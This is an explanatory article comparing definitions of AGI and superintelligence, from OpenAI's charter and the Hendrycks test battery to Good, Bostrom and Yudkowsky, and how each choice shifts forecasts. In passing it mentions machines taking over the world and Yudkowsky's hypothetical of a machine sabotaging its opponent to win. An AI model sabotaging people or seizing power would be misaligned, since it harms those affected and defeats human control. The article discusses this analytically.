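# How superintelligence is defined, and why the definition changes the forecast

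## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as planning, calculating, writing and research. People disagree about which humans it must exceed, by how much and with what tools, and their answers affect when they expect it to arrive. Two forecasters can give dates far apart even if they expect the same machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be correct, because the researcher is dating the first system able to do the work, while the economist is dating the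 point at which employers use such systems widely enough to affect the labour market.

Differences in definition don't explain every disagreement over dates. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. Their report synthesises other people's work (language models drafted most of the prose, and the authors checked it), so it is more useful for describing the disagreement than for measuring how much of it comes from definitions. It also reports that in wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much lead time they thought they had.

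### AI, AGI and superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that perform tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as recognising a face in a photograph or drafting a contract. A narrow AI performs one such task or a group of related ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence exceeds that level.

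Most writers accept that order but draw the lines in different places. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines "full" AGI as performance at or above the top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks. A machine that performs at the level of a human expert, and no higher, on nearly everything would be past AGI and part of the way to superintelligence by the first definition, but would at most have just reached AGI by the second.

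### The seven choices

Anyone who defines superintelligence makes at least seven choices, either openly or by leaving them to the reader.

The task range is the set of tasks on which the AI has to compete and the share of them on which it has to win. Winning at one task is not enough. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that Google's search engine has outdone any single person at recalling facts for at least a decade, and nobody calls it an AGI. Requiring a win at every task may be too strict, because a single weakness would disqualify a machine that outdid people at everything else. Uneven ability was already a practical issue in November 2025, when OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described systems that could beat the smartest humans at some of the hardest intellectual competitions but were still "spikey", with serious weaknesses. Many writers therefore settle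 on "nearly all" or "virtually all" tasks, without specifying how many the AI may fail to win.

The comparator is the person or group the AI must beat. A good pub-quiz player may beat the average customer but lose to the national champion, and by more to a team of eight specialists. Company definitions of AGI often refer only to "humans", which Fletcher and Khan observe could mean the best human at each task, a random one, an average one or all of humanity. According to *Keep the Future Human*, people differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single "human level" to aim at.

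A definition also has to settle which tools the humans in the comparison may use. Here, an unaided human works without AI but may use books and ordinary search. An AI-assisted human may use AI systems too, and the definition then has to specify which ones. This is difficult because human tools keep improving. Genewein and colleagues point out that if people may use anything, they could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. To avoid this, they allow the humans only the technology of 2010. OpenAI, by contrast, allows the humans to use AI.

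The details of a definition are easily lost when others restate it. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, introduced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI. Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"* reprints this opening. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (Goldman, 2026) also compares AI with the smartest humans but omits the AI assistance. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) describes superintelligence as software that can outperform "humans" at all kinds of tasks, while *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* compares it with "the collective brilliance of humanity". All three articles covered the same document, but readers who relied on different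 ones would expect different systems.

A definition of superintelligence has to settle the margin by which the AI must surpass people. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, describes superintelligence as machines "more intelligent than the smartest humans", which a narrow lead would satisfy. The reference publisher EBSCO requires a general intelligence that "vastly exceeds" that of the smartest humans. The margin became a policy question on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company named perplexity as its closest approximation of "model IQ", for use alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)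 explains. It can be used to rank models against each other, but it does not by itself give the distance between a model and a person, so a limit "relative to people" also needs a measure that includes human performance.

A definition also has to settle how much time and money the system may use. If one painter needs a month for a house that a crew finishes in two days, which of them is better at painting houses depends on the deadline and the budget. Genewein and colleagues give their human experts ten years on a problem and expect a superintelligence to do the same work at least ten times faster, but they set no limit on price. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, assuming recent trends in hardware and software continue. At a fourfold annual decline, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just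 under $1,000 in ten. Two forecasters could therefore give dates years apart for the same system if one counts it as soon as anybody can run it at any price and the other only once a small firm can afford it.

A definition also has to settle whether copies of a system are judged together or individually. One call-centre worker cannot outdo the whole call centre, but ten thousand copies of that worker might. Software is easy to copy, and Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Keep the Future Human's "bare baseline" for superintelligence is likewise a large number of AGIs, each better than the top human expert, well coordinated and running at 100 times human speed. If copies are judged together, getting from AGI to superintelligence depends partly on how many computers are available, whereas if each copy has to qualify alone,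 more computers help only if they make the individual system more capable.

Finally, a definition has to specify who decides whether a system meets it, because different judges may reach different verdicts. Fletcher and Khan describe a term in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI under which independent experts would verify a claim that AGI had arrived. The common definitions of superintelligence don't specify a judge, and company executives are free to announce their own verdicts. At a conference in Abu Dhabi late in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI had been mostly less smart than the best scientists at the start of the year and was now mostly smarter. *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, noted that he gave no concrete evidence.

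OpenAI had by then announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and had released hundreds of other manuscripts. The essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) accepts that these achievements are impressive but denies that they show an ability to invent new concepts and theories. Two judges could disagree about whether the same machine had beaten the scientists if one counted solved problems and the other looked for new theories.

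### A chess program against the list

The best chess programs beat every human player, even the strongest, so consistently that nobody disputes the margin. They run on ordinary computers and play under the same clock as their opponents. One copy is enough to win, and the rules of chess determine the winner.

The program lacks task range, since it cannot write a letter or plan a holiday. Keep the Future Human therefore lists chess programs under narrow AI, and Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, a program with superhuman skill at the board game Go, for the same reason. The machine's advantage also depends on which tools the human champion may use, and it disappears if the champion can consult the same program during the game and copy its moves.

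### Four definitions side by side

The best-known definition compares AI with the best individual human. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) traces much of its influence to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. OpenAI's 2026 wording compares AI with the best humans assisted by AI, and Google DeepMind's researchers compare it with a large organisation of experts. The Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, averages a system's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more, and involves no comparison with humans. In the table, "open" marks a choice that the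 short wording leaves to the reader.

| Choice | Best individual human | AI-assisted human | Large organisation | Universal measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task range | Nearly all cognitive domains | Open | Virtually all human tasks and domains | All computable tasks |
| Comparator | The best or smartest people | The smartest people | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | None |
| Comparator's tools | Open | AI, of an unspecified kind | Technology of 2010 | Not applicable |
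| Margin | From "exceeds" to "vastly exceeds" | Open | A reliable win | A position on a continuous scale |
| Time and resources | Open | Open | Ten years for the experts, one year or less for the AI | Outside the score |
| Copies | Open | Open | Millions can count as one system | Whatever acts as one agent |
| Judge | Open | Open | Open | A formula that nobody can compute exactly |

The two shortest definitions have the most open cells, and they are also the ones a newspaper reader is most likely to see. In a 2024 remark quoted by Salim, Altman said that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. A listener can't tell from this which column he had in mind, and "a few thousand" days could be from about five years to well over twenty.

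### Ability, use and power

All four columns concern ability, meaning what a system can do. Ability is separate from how widely people use the system and from its power, or what it can bring about in the world.

An AI system's abilities can go unused if its developer holds it back or customers are slow to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it reaches widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so electricity is a weak guide to the length of the delay. But fast adoption does not guarantee a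 large effect. In a November 2025 post, OpenAI noted that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to be mistaken for a person, and that daily life had mostly carried on as before.

Power depends on access, money and authority as well as on ability. A brilliant analyst whose reports nobody reads has less power than a mediocre official who signs the orders. According to Salim, Bostrom's book spread the idea that machines more capable than humans might one day take over the world. That is a claim about power, so it needs an argument for how greater ability would lead to power. OpenAI assumes a similar link between ability and power when it proposes to limit how smart AI becomes so that people stay in control.

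Genewein and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They say that the laws of physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations would still limit it, and that it might not be able to "cure" ageing or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. Sarma and colleagues warn, however, that even systems well short of AGI could pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion.

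## The lower threshold: competing definitions of artificial general intelligence

People also disagree about where to set the threshold for AGI, the level that superintelligence exceeds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) mentions a survey from two decades ago that had already found more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Most of the influential definitions of AGI now measure one of four things: paid work, scores on tests of mental ability, rank against human performers, or efficiency at learning. A system could do well on one measure and poorly on another, just as a trainee with excellent exam marks might be slow to learn the job.

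### Economic value

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company published the charter in 2018, and the wording was still on its website in August 2026.

This is a higher bar than many paraphrases suggest. A system that drafts good contracts only while a lawyer prompts it and checks every clause is not highly autonomous, and a system that only equals human workers does not outperform them. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's threshold as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which omits autonomy, lets a system qualify by matching humans and leaves out physical work. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition that also lets a system qualify by matching humans. OpenAI itself has used looser wording, describing AGI on a web page titled *Our vision for the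 future of AGI* as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work.

To test a system against the charter, somebody would have to list the kinds of paid work, give each a weight and compare the system with human workers at each one. The weights can decide the result. Suppose a town has 60 shop and care workers who earn £25,000 each and 40 office workers who earn £75,000 each. An AI that outperforms only the office workers has beaten people at 40% of the town's jobs, but those jobs account for two-thirds of its wages. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs or to money. Aguilera Briones adds that it also doesn't specify how good the work must be, how much supervision the system may have, or what it may cost. Some forecasters use a more definite threshold, the automation of more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.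 They count a role once AI could fill it, whether or not any employer has made the switch, but it is hard to establish that AI could fill a role before somebody tries it.

An economic definition is attractive because it measures AGI's effect on work, which is what many people want to know about. It is less suitable as a measure of intelligence. Aguilera Briones points out that a system can displace a worker because it is cheap and easy to copy, even if it doesn't match the worker's thinking, and that it can also match people at kinds of thinking that nobody pays for.

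### What became of the AGI clause

OpenAI also needed a definition of AGI for its contract with Microsoft. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's rights depended on when AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from 2019 on and quotes a December 2024 press report about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

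Such a figure would be easier to verify than general intelligence. But the reported wording refers to the ability to generate the profits, so it isn't clear whether a system would have to earn them before it qualified. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects the test because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also generate billions of dollars. The test could also miss a generally intelligent system, since one that its owner gave away would earn nothing.

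According to Fortune, until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. The two companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) described, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 in any case.

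In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed, but they changed the agreement again in April. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence for models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

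They are very likely right about the licence and the payments, which now run to fixed dates. The announcement does not mention Microsoft's access to research methods, so the panel may still have a role. The charter's definition remains in place, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less emphasis on AGI in the principles Altman published that April.

### A battery of cognitive tests

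Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The 33 authors include AI researchers and a specialist in human intelligence testing. Their definition covers only mental ability, and they use a separate term, "replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

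Hendrycks and colleagues base their tests on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and working out which results tended to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues' tests cover ten domains, each worth 10% of the AGI score, and a system has to score 100% to count as AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
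|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that learned methods alone cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
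| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain has smaller parts. In reasoning, for example, induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's minds are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. In one adaptation test, the system has to sort cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. GPT-5 scored two points for induction and none for adaptation. A typical question on memory storage is about the main conflict in a film that the user showed the system the previous weekend.

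People grade the answers by hand. The paper describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed question set, so graders can write new questions if they suspect that a developer trained its model on the published ones. But two graders may give the same system different scores. GPT-5 scored 58% in early versions of the paper.

A developer cannot pass this battery by choosing the tasks at which its system excels, because psychologists set its main categories long before anyone used them to test chatbots. Unlike the charter, the definition also specifies which human the system is compared with. But the standard is higher than "well-educated adult" implies. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every domain they test, so many people with degrees would score below that.

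Aguilera Briones questions whether the tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. A child who can repeat a long list of numbers backwards probably has a good working memory for other things too. Psychologists have checked that link in people, but nobody can assume it holds in a language model.

Developers can also hide a model's weaknesses by working around them. A programmer may paste an entire codebase into a model's input each morning because the model remembers nothing from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an inefficient substitute for memory that fails on jobs requiring weeks of accumulated context. An opponent could reply that people also supplement their memory, by keeping notebooks. This again raises the question of which tools a definition allows, this time for the machine.

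The ten equal weights are also open to challenge. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent, yet a zero for memory storage lowers its total by only ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

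*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the way of averaging instead. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages, their generalised mean is

M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. As p falls, high scores in some domains compensate less for low scores in others. At p = ½ GPT-5 scores about 49%. At p = 0 the formula is the geometric mean, which is zero if any domain score is zero. The paper combines the results over a range of values of p, which gives GPT-5 about 24%. This deals with Reynolds's objection, but it makes the outcome very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been more than 48% instead of zero.

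In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought that no system was likely to score 100% on their battery within a year. Nobody can use the battery to check that forecast without scores for later models, and in August 2026 the website they maintain for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Levels instead of a pass mark

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in a 2023 paper called *Levels of AGI*, rate a system on two axes. Performance is how well it does compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. The paper has five levels of performance above "no AI":

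| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

To reach the 90th percentile at translation, a system has to do at least as well as 90 out of 100 people who can translate. Each level has a narrow and a general version. A top chess program is superhuman but narrow. A general system must perform at its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and may do better or worse on the rest. Morris and colleagues call a general system at the top level artificial superintelligence.

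Aguilera Briones reports that the framework places frontier language models at "Emerging AGI", and that "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, from the same company, put the threshold at roughly the same level. Anyone who announces "AGI" under this framework therefore has to specify which level, because the first and last are very far apart.

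The framework rates autonomy on a separate scale. Sarma and colleagues group it with definitions based on pursuing goals independently, but according to Aguilera Briones, a system's autonomy doesn't affect its level. On that reading, a system could be an expert general AI even if it only answered questions. It wouldn't qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy.

The levels are useful because they let people agree on part of the answer. Two observers may both accept that a chatbot is general and argue only about how good it is. The levels also make it harder for either side to shift the threshold, since a system that improves moves up a level and the earlier levels stay the same.

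Morris and colleagues describe what a suitable set of benchmarks would need but do not supply one, so most of the test still has to be built. Someone would have to choose the tasks, find skilled adults for each and measure their performance. The result could depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. A system that is above the median at writing and programming but below it at reading diagrams might be rated competent on one list of tasks and not on another. Aguilera Briones also notes that a laboratory wrote the framework and that it has no fixed procedure for revision. This matters if a regulator wants to adopt the framework, but it is not evidence that the placements are biased.

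### Efficiency at learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differed from anything it had met. Chollet argued against measuring skill itself because a developer can produce it with enough training data.

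Suppose two people speak Italian equally well, one after a summer in Rome and the other after fifteen years of evening classes. A test of skill would give them the same mark, while Chollet would rate the first as more intelligent in this respect. If she already spoke Spanish, he would give her less credit, because she started with more. If her examiner asked about things that her lessons had never covered, she would get more. In rough terms the measure is

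difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. A language model has read far more than any person could in a lifetime, so a high mark in a law exam is weak evidence of intelligence on this view. To turn the measure into a definition of AGI, one has to add a threshold, and the natural one is learning new skills as efficiently as a person does.

Chollet's practical test is a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, and the organisers keep some puzzles private so that nobody can train on them. The best competition entry in 2025 solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version, though AI systems have since improved quickly on such puzzles. The third version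 uses interactive games, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes as testing what novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation have in common.

The puzzles measure only part of the formula. Their unfamiliarity limits how much relevant experience a solver has, and they are scored on whether the solver succeeds. Outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model's training data to calculate how much experience went into an answer.

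Chollet's approach can expose a weakness that other tests miss. A system may do well on every kind of problem in its training data and still fail on the first unfamiliar kind, which a high average on familiar tasks would not reveal. The main criticism, as Aguilera Briones puts it, is that the benchmark may measure a talent for one class of abstract puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and that ordinary people solve them, so a failure points to a real gap. That reply is fair for failures but helps less in interpreting success, because a system that does well at grids and games may still be unable to learn a trade.

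### Whether AGI has already arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers with long careers at Google, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. They accepted that the leading language models of the time made many mistakes, but said the models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and take on tasks they had not been specifically built for. Chen and co-authors made the same claim in 2026, arguing that general intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, because then no human would have it.

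If AGI simply means AI that is not narrow, there is a strong argument that some chatbots qualify. A single chatbot can translate a letter, explain a tax form and write a short computer program.

The best reply is that breadth alone does not amount to human-level ability. Hendrycks and colleagues score GPT-4, released the same year as the essay, at 27%. Yet the two sides need not disagree about anything GPT-4 did. Aguilera Briones observes the same pattern in the argument over another 2023 paper's claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI. People largely agreed on what the model could do and disagreed on whether to call it general intelligence.

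Aguilera Briones also tested a simplified version of the claim: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper finds that the claim succeeds only under a definition based on broad performance, where the claimant chooses the tasks. It fails under the test battery, the DeepMind levels and the learning measure, and it cannot be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI is replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise independently. The most persuasive point, which does not depend on the scoring, is that the claim takes the well-educated adult from the stricter definitions but requires AI to outperform that adult only on "many" tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require a match in all ten domains.

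Supporters of the claim sometimes complain that critics change the definition of AGI whenever a system meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". The complaint has some force against their test battery, which they adapted for AI in 2025, after GPT-5 was available. It has little force against OpenAI's charter or Chollet's definition, because both predate ChatGPT by several years.

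### Applying the definitions to GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest model for which Hendrycks and colleagues have published a score. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the verdicts below do not cover the best systems of late 2026.

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-5 | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided, probably not AGI | Inferred: Aguilera Briones finds no verdict for systems of this period, and OpenAI's agreement of October 2025 still treated AGI as a future event |
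| Cognitive test battery | Not AGI, at 57% | Published by Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeepMind levels | "Emerging AGI", the lowest level | Published for frontier language models as a group; inferred for GPT-5 |
| Learning efficiency | Probably not AGI | Inferred from the weak ARC-AGI-2 results of 2025 and GPT-5's zero for adaptation in the test battery |
| Broad performance, as in the "already here" claim | AGI | Inferred: Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted weaker models |

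The inference about the DeepMind levels is the least secure. Morris and colleagues wrote two years before GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues gave full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. GPT-5 might have reached "Competent" on a list of mostly written tasks. The inference about learning is also indirect, because the ARC-AGI-2 result comes from a competition entry and the adaptation test is worth a single point.

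Stronger models could increase the disagreement. GPT-5 fell 43 points short of AGI in the battery, but it already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. A successor that solved open problems in mathematics would therefore get the same ten points for mathematics, and if it still could not remember last weekend's film, its total could not exceed 90%. It could nevertheless move up the DeepMind levels, and it might outperform people at enough paid work to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter.

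## Far better than the best individual human

The oldest definition of superintelligence requires a machine to beat the best person in each field by a wide margin, and many people who write about the subject still use some version of it. A system could meet most definitions of AGI but not this one if it still lost to the best physicists at physics and the best negotiators at negotiation.

### From Good to Bostrom

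The British statistician I. J. Good published the earliest well-known version of this definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

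Before he defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an explosion would begin once there was a machine "good enough" to design a better one. That requires skill at only one task. The 1965 definition adds every other intellectual activity, which isn't necessary for the argument. A machine that was brilliant at designing computers but couldn't write poetry would not be ultraintelligent, but it might still start an explosion.

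Nick Bostrom used a different word and a slightly looser definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), he described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among the fields. Such an intellect could run on one computer, a network of computers or laboratory-grown brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. People now often quote the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

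| | Good, 1965 | Bostrom, 1997 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Any man, "however clever" | "The best human brains" | "Humans" |
| Margin | "Far surpass" | "Much smarter" | "Greatly exceeds" |
| Task range | "All the intellectual activities" | "Practically every field" | "Virtually all domains of interest" |

The required margin over humans hardly changed, since "far", "much" and "greatly" are too vague to rank. The requirement on the range of tasks became looser. A machine would fail Good's definition if one person kept pace with it at one intellectual activity, whereas Bostrom's allows a few exceptions. "Domains of interest" also excludes fields that nobody cares about, although it doesn't specify whose interest counts.

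The 2014 wording no longer mentions the best humans. Read literally, it might include a machine that was far better than ordinary people but only as good as the best. Bostrom probably didn't intend that. In a short essay on the website Edge, his standard is an intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain".

Beating the best person in every field is much harder than beating any one person, because the best surgeon is rarely also the best composer. Keep the Future Human similarly says of its "full" AGI that no human has that kind of intelligence, though a large group of top experts would if somebody could combine them. A machine that only tied with the best specialist in each field would already have a wider range of expert ability than anyone alive.

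### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. They roughly match three advantages he lists in the shorter essay: machines can run faster than brains, are easy to copy, and may have better architectures and learning methods.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. According to Bostrom's essay, an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. If engineers scanned a human brain and ran the copy as software at that speed, it would do about 900 years of work in an eight-hour day.

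A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any thinking system that exists today. It could be a million copies of a competent chemist, each testing a different drug and immediately sharing the result with the others. In 1997 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. His 2014 book lets a collective qualify if it is far more capable than present-day organisations, so existing companies still don't qualify.

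Whether a collective counts as an "intellect" may depend on how closely its members communicate. Good (1962) imagined machines in such close contact that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter. The gap between humans and chimpanzees illustrates the difference. A thousand chimpanzees given a thousand years would not prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because neither more time nor more chimpanzees would make up for their lack of intelligence.

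That comparison makes it unclear whether speed alone is enough. Suppose engineers copy the brain of an average accountant and run it a million times faster. By Bostrom's 2014 account, the copy is a speed superintelligence. By his 1997 wording, whether it qualifies depends on what "smarter" means. If the copy and a leading physicist each had a week to solve a new problem, the copy might well win, because it could spend the equivalent of 19,000 years studying physics. But even with unlimited time, it might never have an idea beyond an average accountant's ability. So a fast copy of an ordinary mind has a good claim to qualify if the definition compares what people and machines can finish in a fixed time, and a much weaker claim if it compares what they could finish with unlimited time.

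The existing labels don't settle this. *Superintelligence*, an entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala in the AI Alignment Forum's online reference work, reports that people sometimes call a superintelligence developed from humans "weak", and gives the copied brain as an example. But "weak" here refers to where the mind came from, and a "weak" superintelligence could outperform a "strong" one.

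### Yudkowsky's scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a five-level scale to rate a machine's performance separately in each domain.

| Level | Performance in the domain |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most people |
| Par-human | About as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than everyone most of the time, and better than most people all of the time |
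| Strongly superhuman | Better than everyone by a significant margin |
| Optimal | Impossible to improve on |

On this scale, a superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Noughts and crosses shows why Yudkowsky needs the "optimal" level. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, and a child can learn to make none, so no machine will ever beat a careful child. If superintelligence required a large lead in every domain, this game would make it impossible. Many everyday tasks have a similar ceiling, such as spelling common words or adding up a short bill.

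The ceiling applies only within the rules. Yudkowsky points out that a machine that badly wanted to win a real game of noughts and crosses might sabotage its opponent.

He adds that a superintelligence would still make mistakes, but no person should be able to predict which way it will err. It could not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, for example, but no person should be able to say in advance that its estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the machine would already have accounted for their weight. Likewise, nobody should be able to find a plan that would serve the machine's goals better than the one it chose.

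This offers a partial test that doesn't require measuring intelligence in units. If people could regularly predict the direction of a machine's errors, that would be strong evidence that it was not superintelligent. Testing its plans is harder, because people would first have to know what the machine was trying to achieve. Yudkowsky also expects its estimates to hold up against human groups as well as individuals, which is a higher standard than Bostrom's.

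### What recent texts would cover

Campaigners and legislators now use these definitions to say what people may build. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. The Statement itself doesn't define the term, but a paragraph of context above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's 1997 wording. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shortened this to AI that is "vastly more capable than humans", which increases the margin over humans and omits the range of tasks.

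The Statement would still allow AGI and machines that are superhuman in one field. But it would prohibit developing superintelligence, and developers may not know how capable a system will be until they have trained it. The commentator Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to oppose any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, the prohibition would also stop some projects whose systems would have fallen short of the definition. More than 71,000 people have signed the Statement, though some would have preferred different wording. Zvi mentions that Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, supported it but would have written a different statement.

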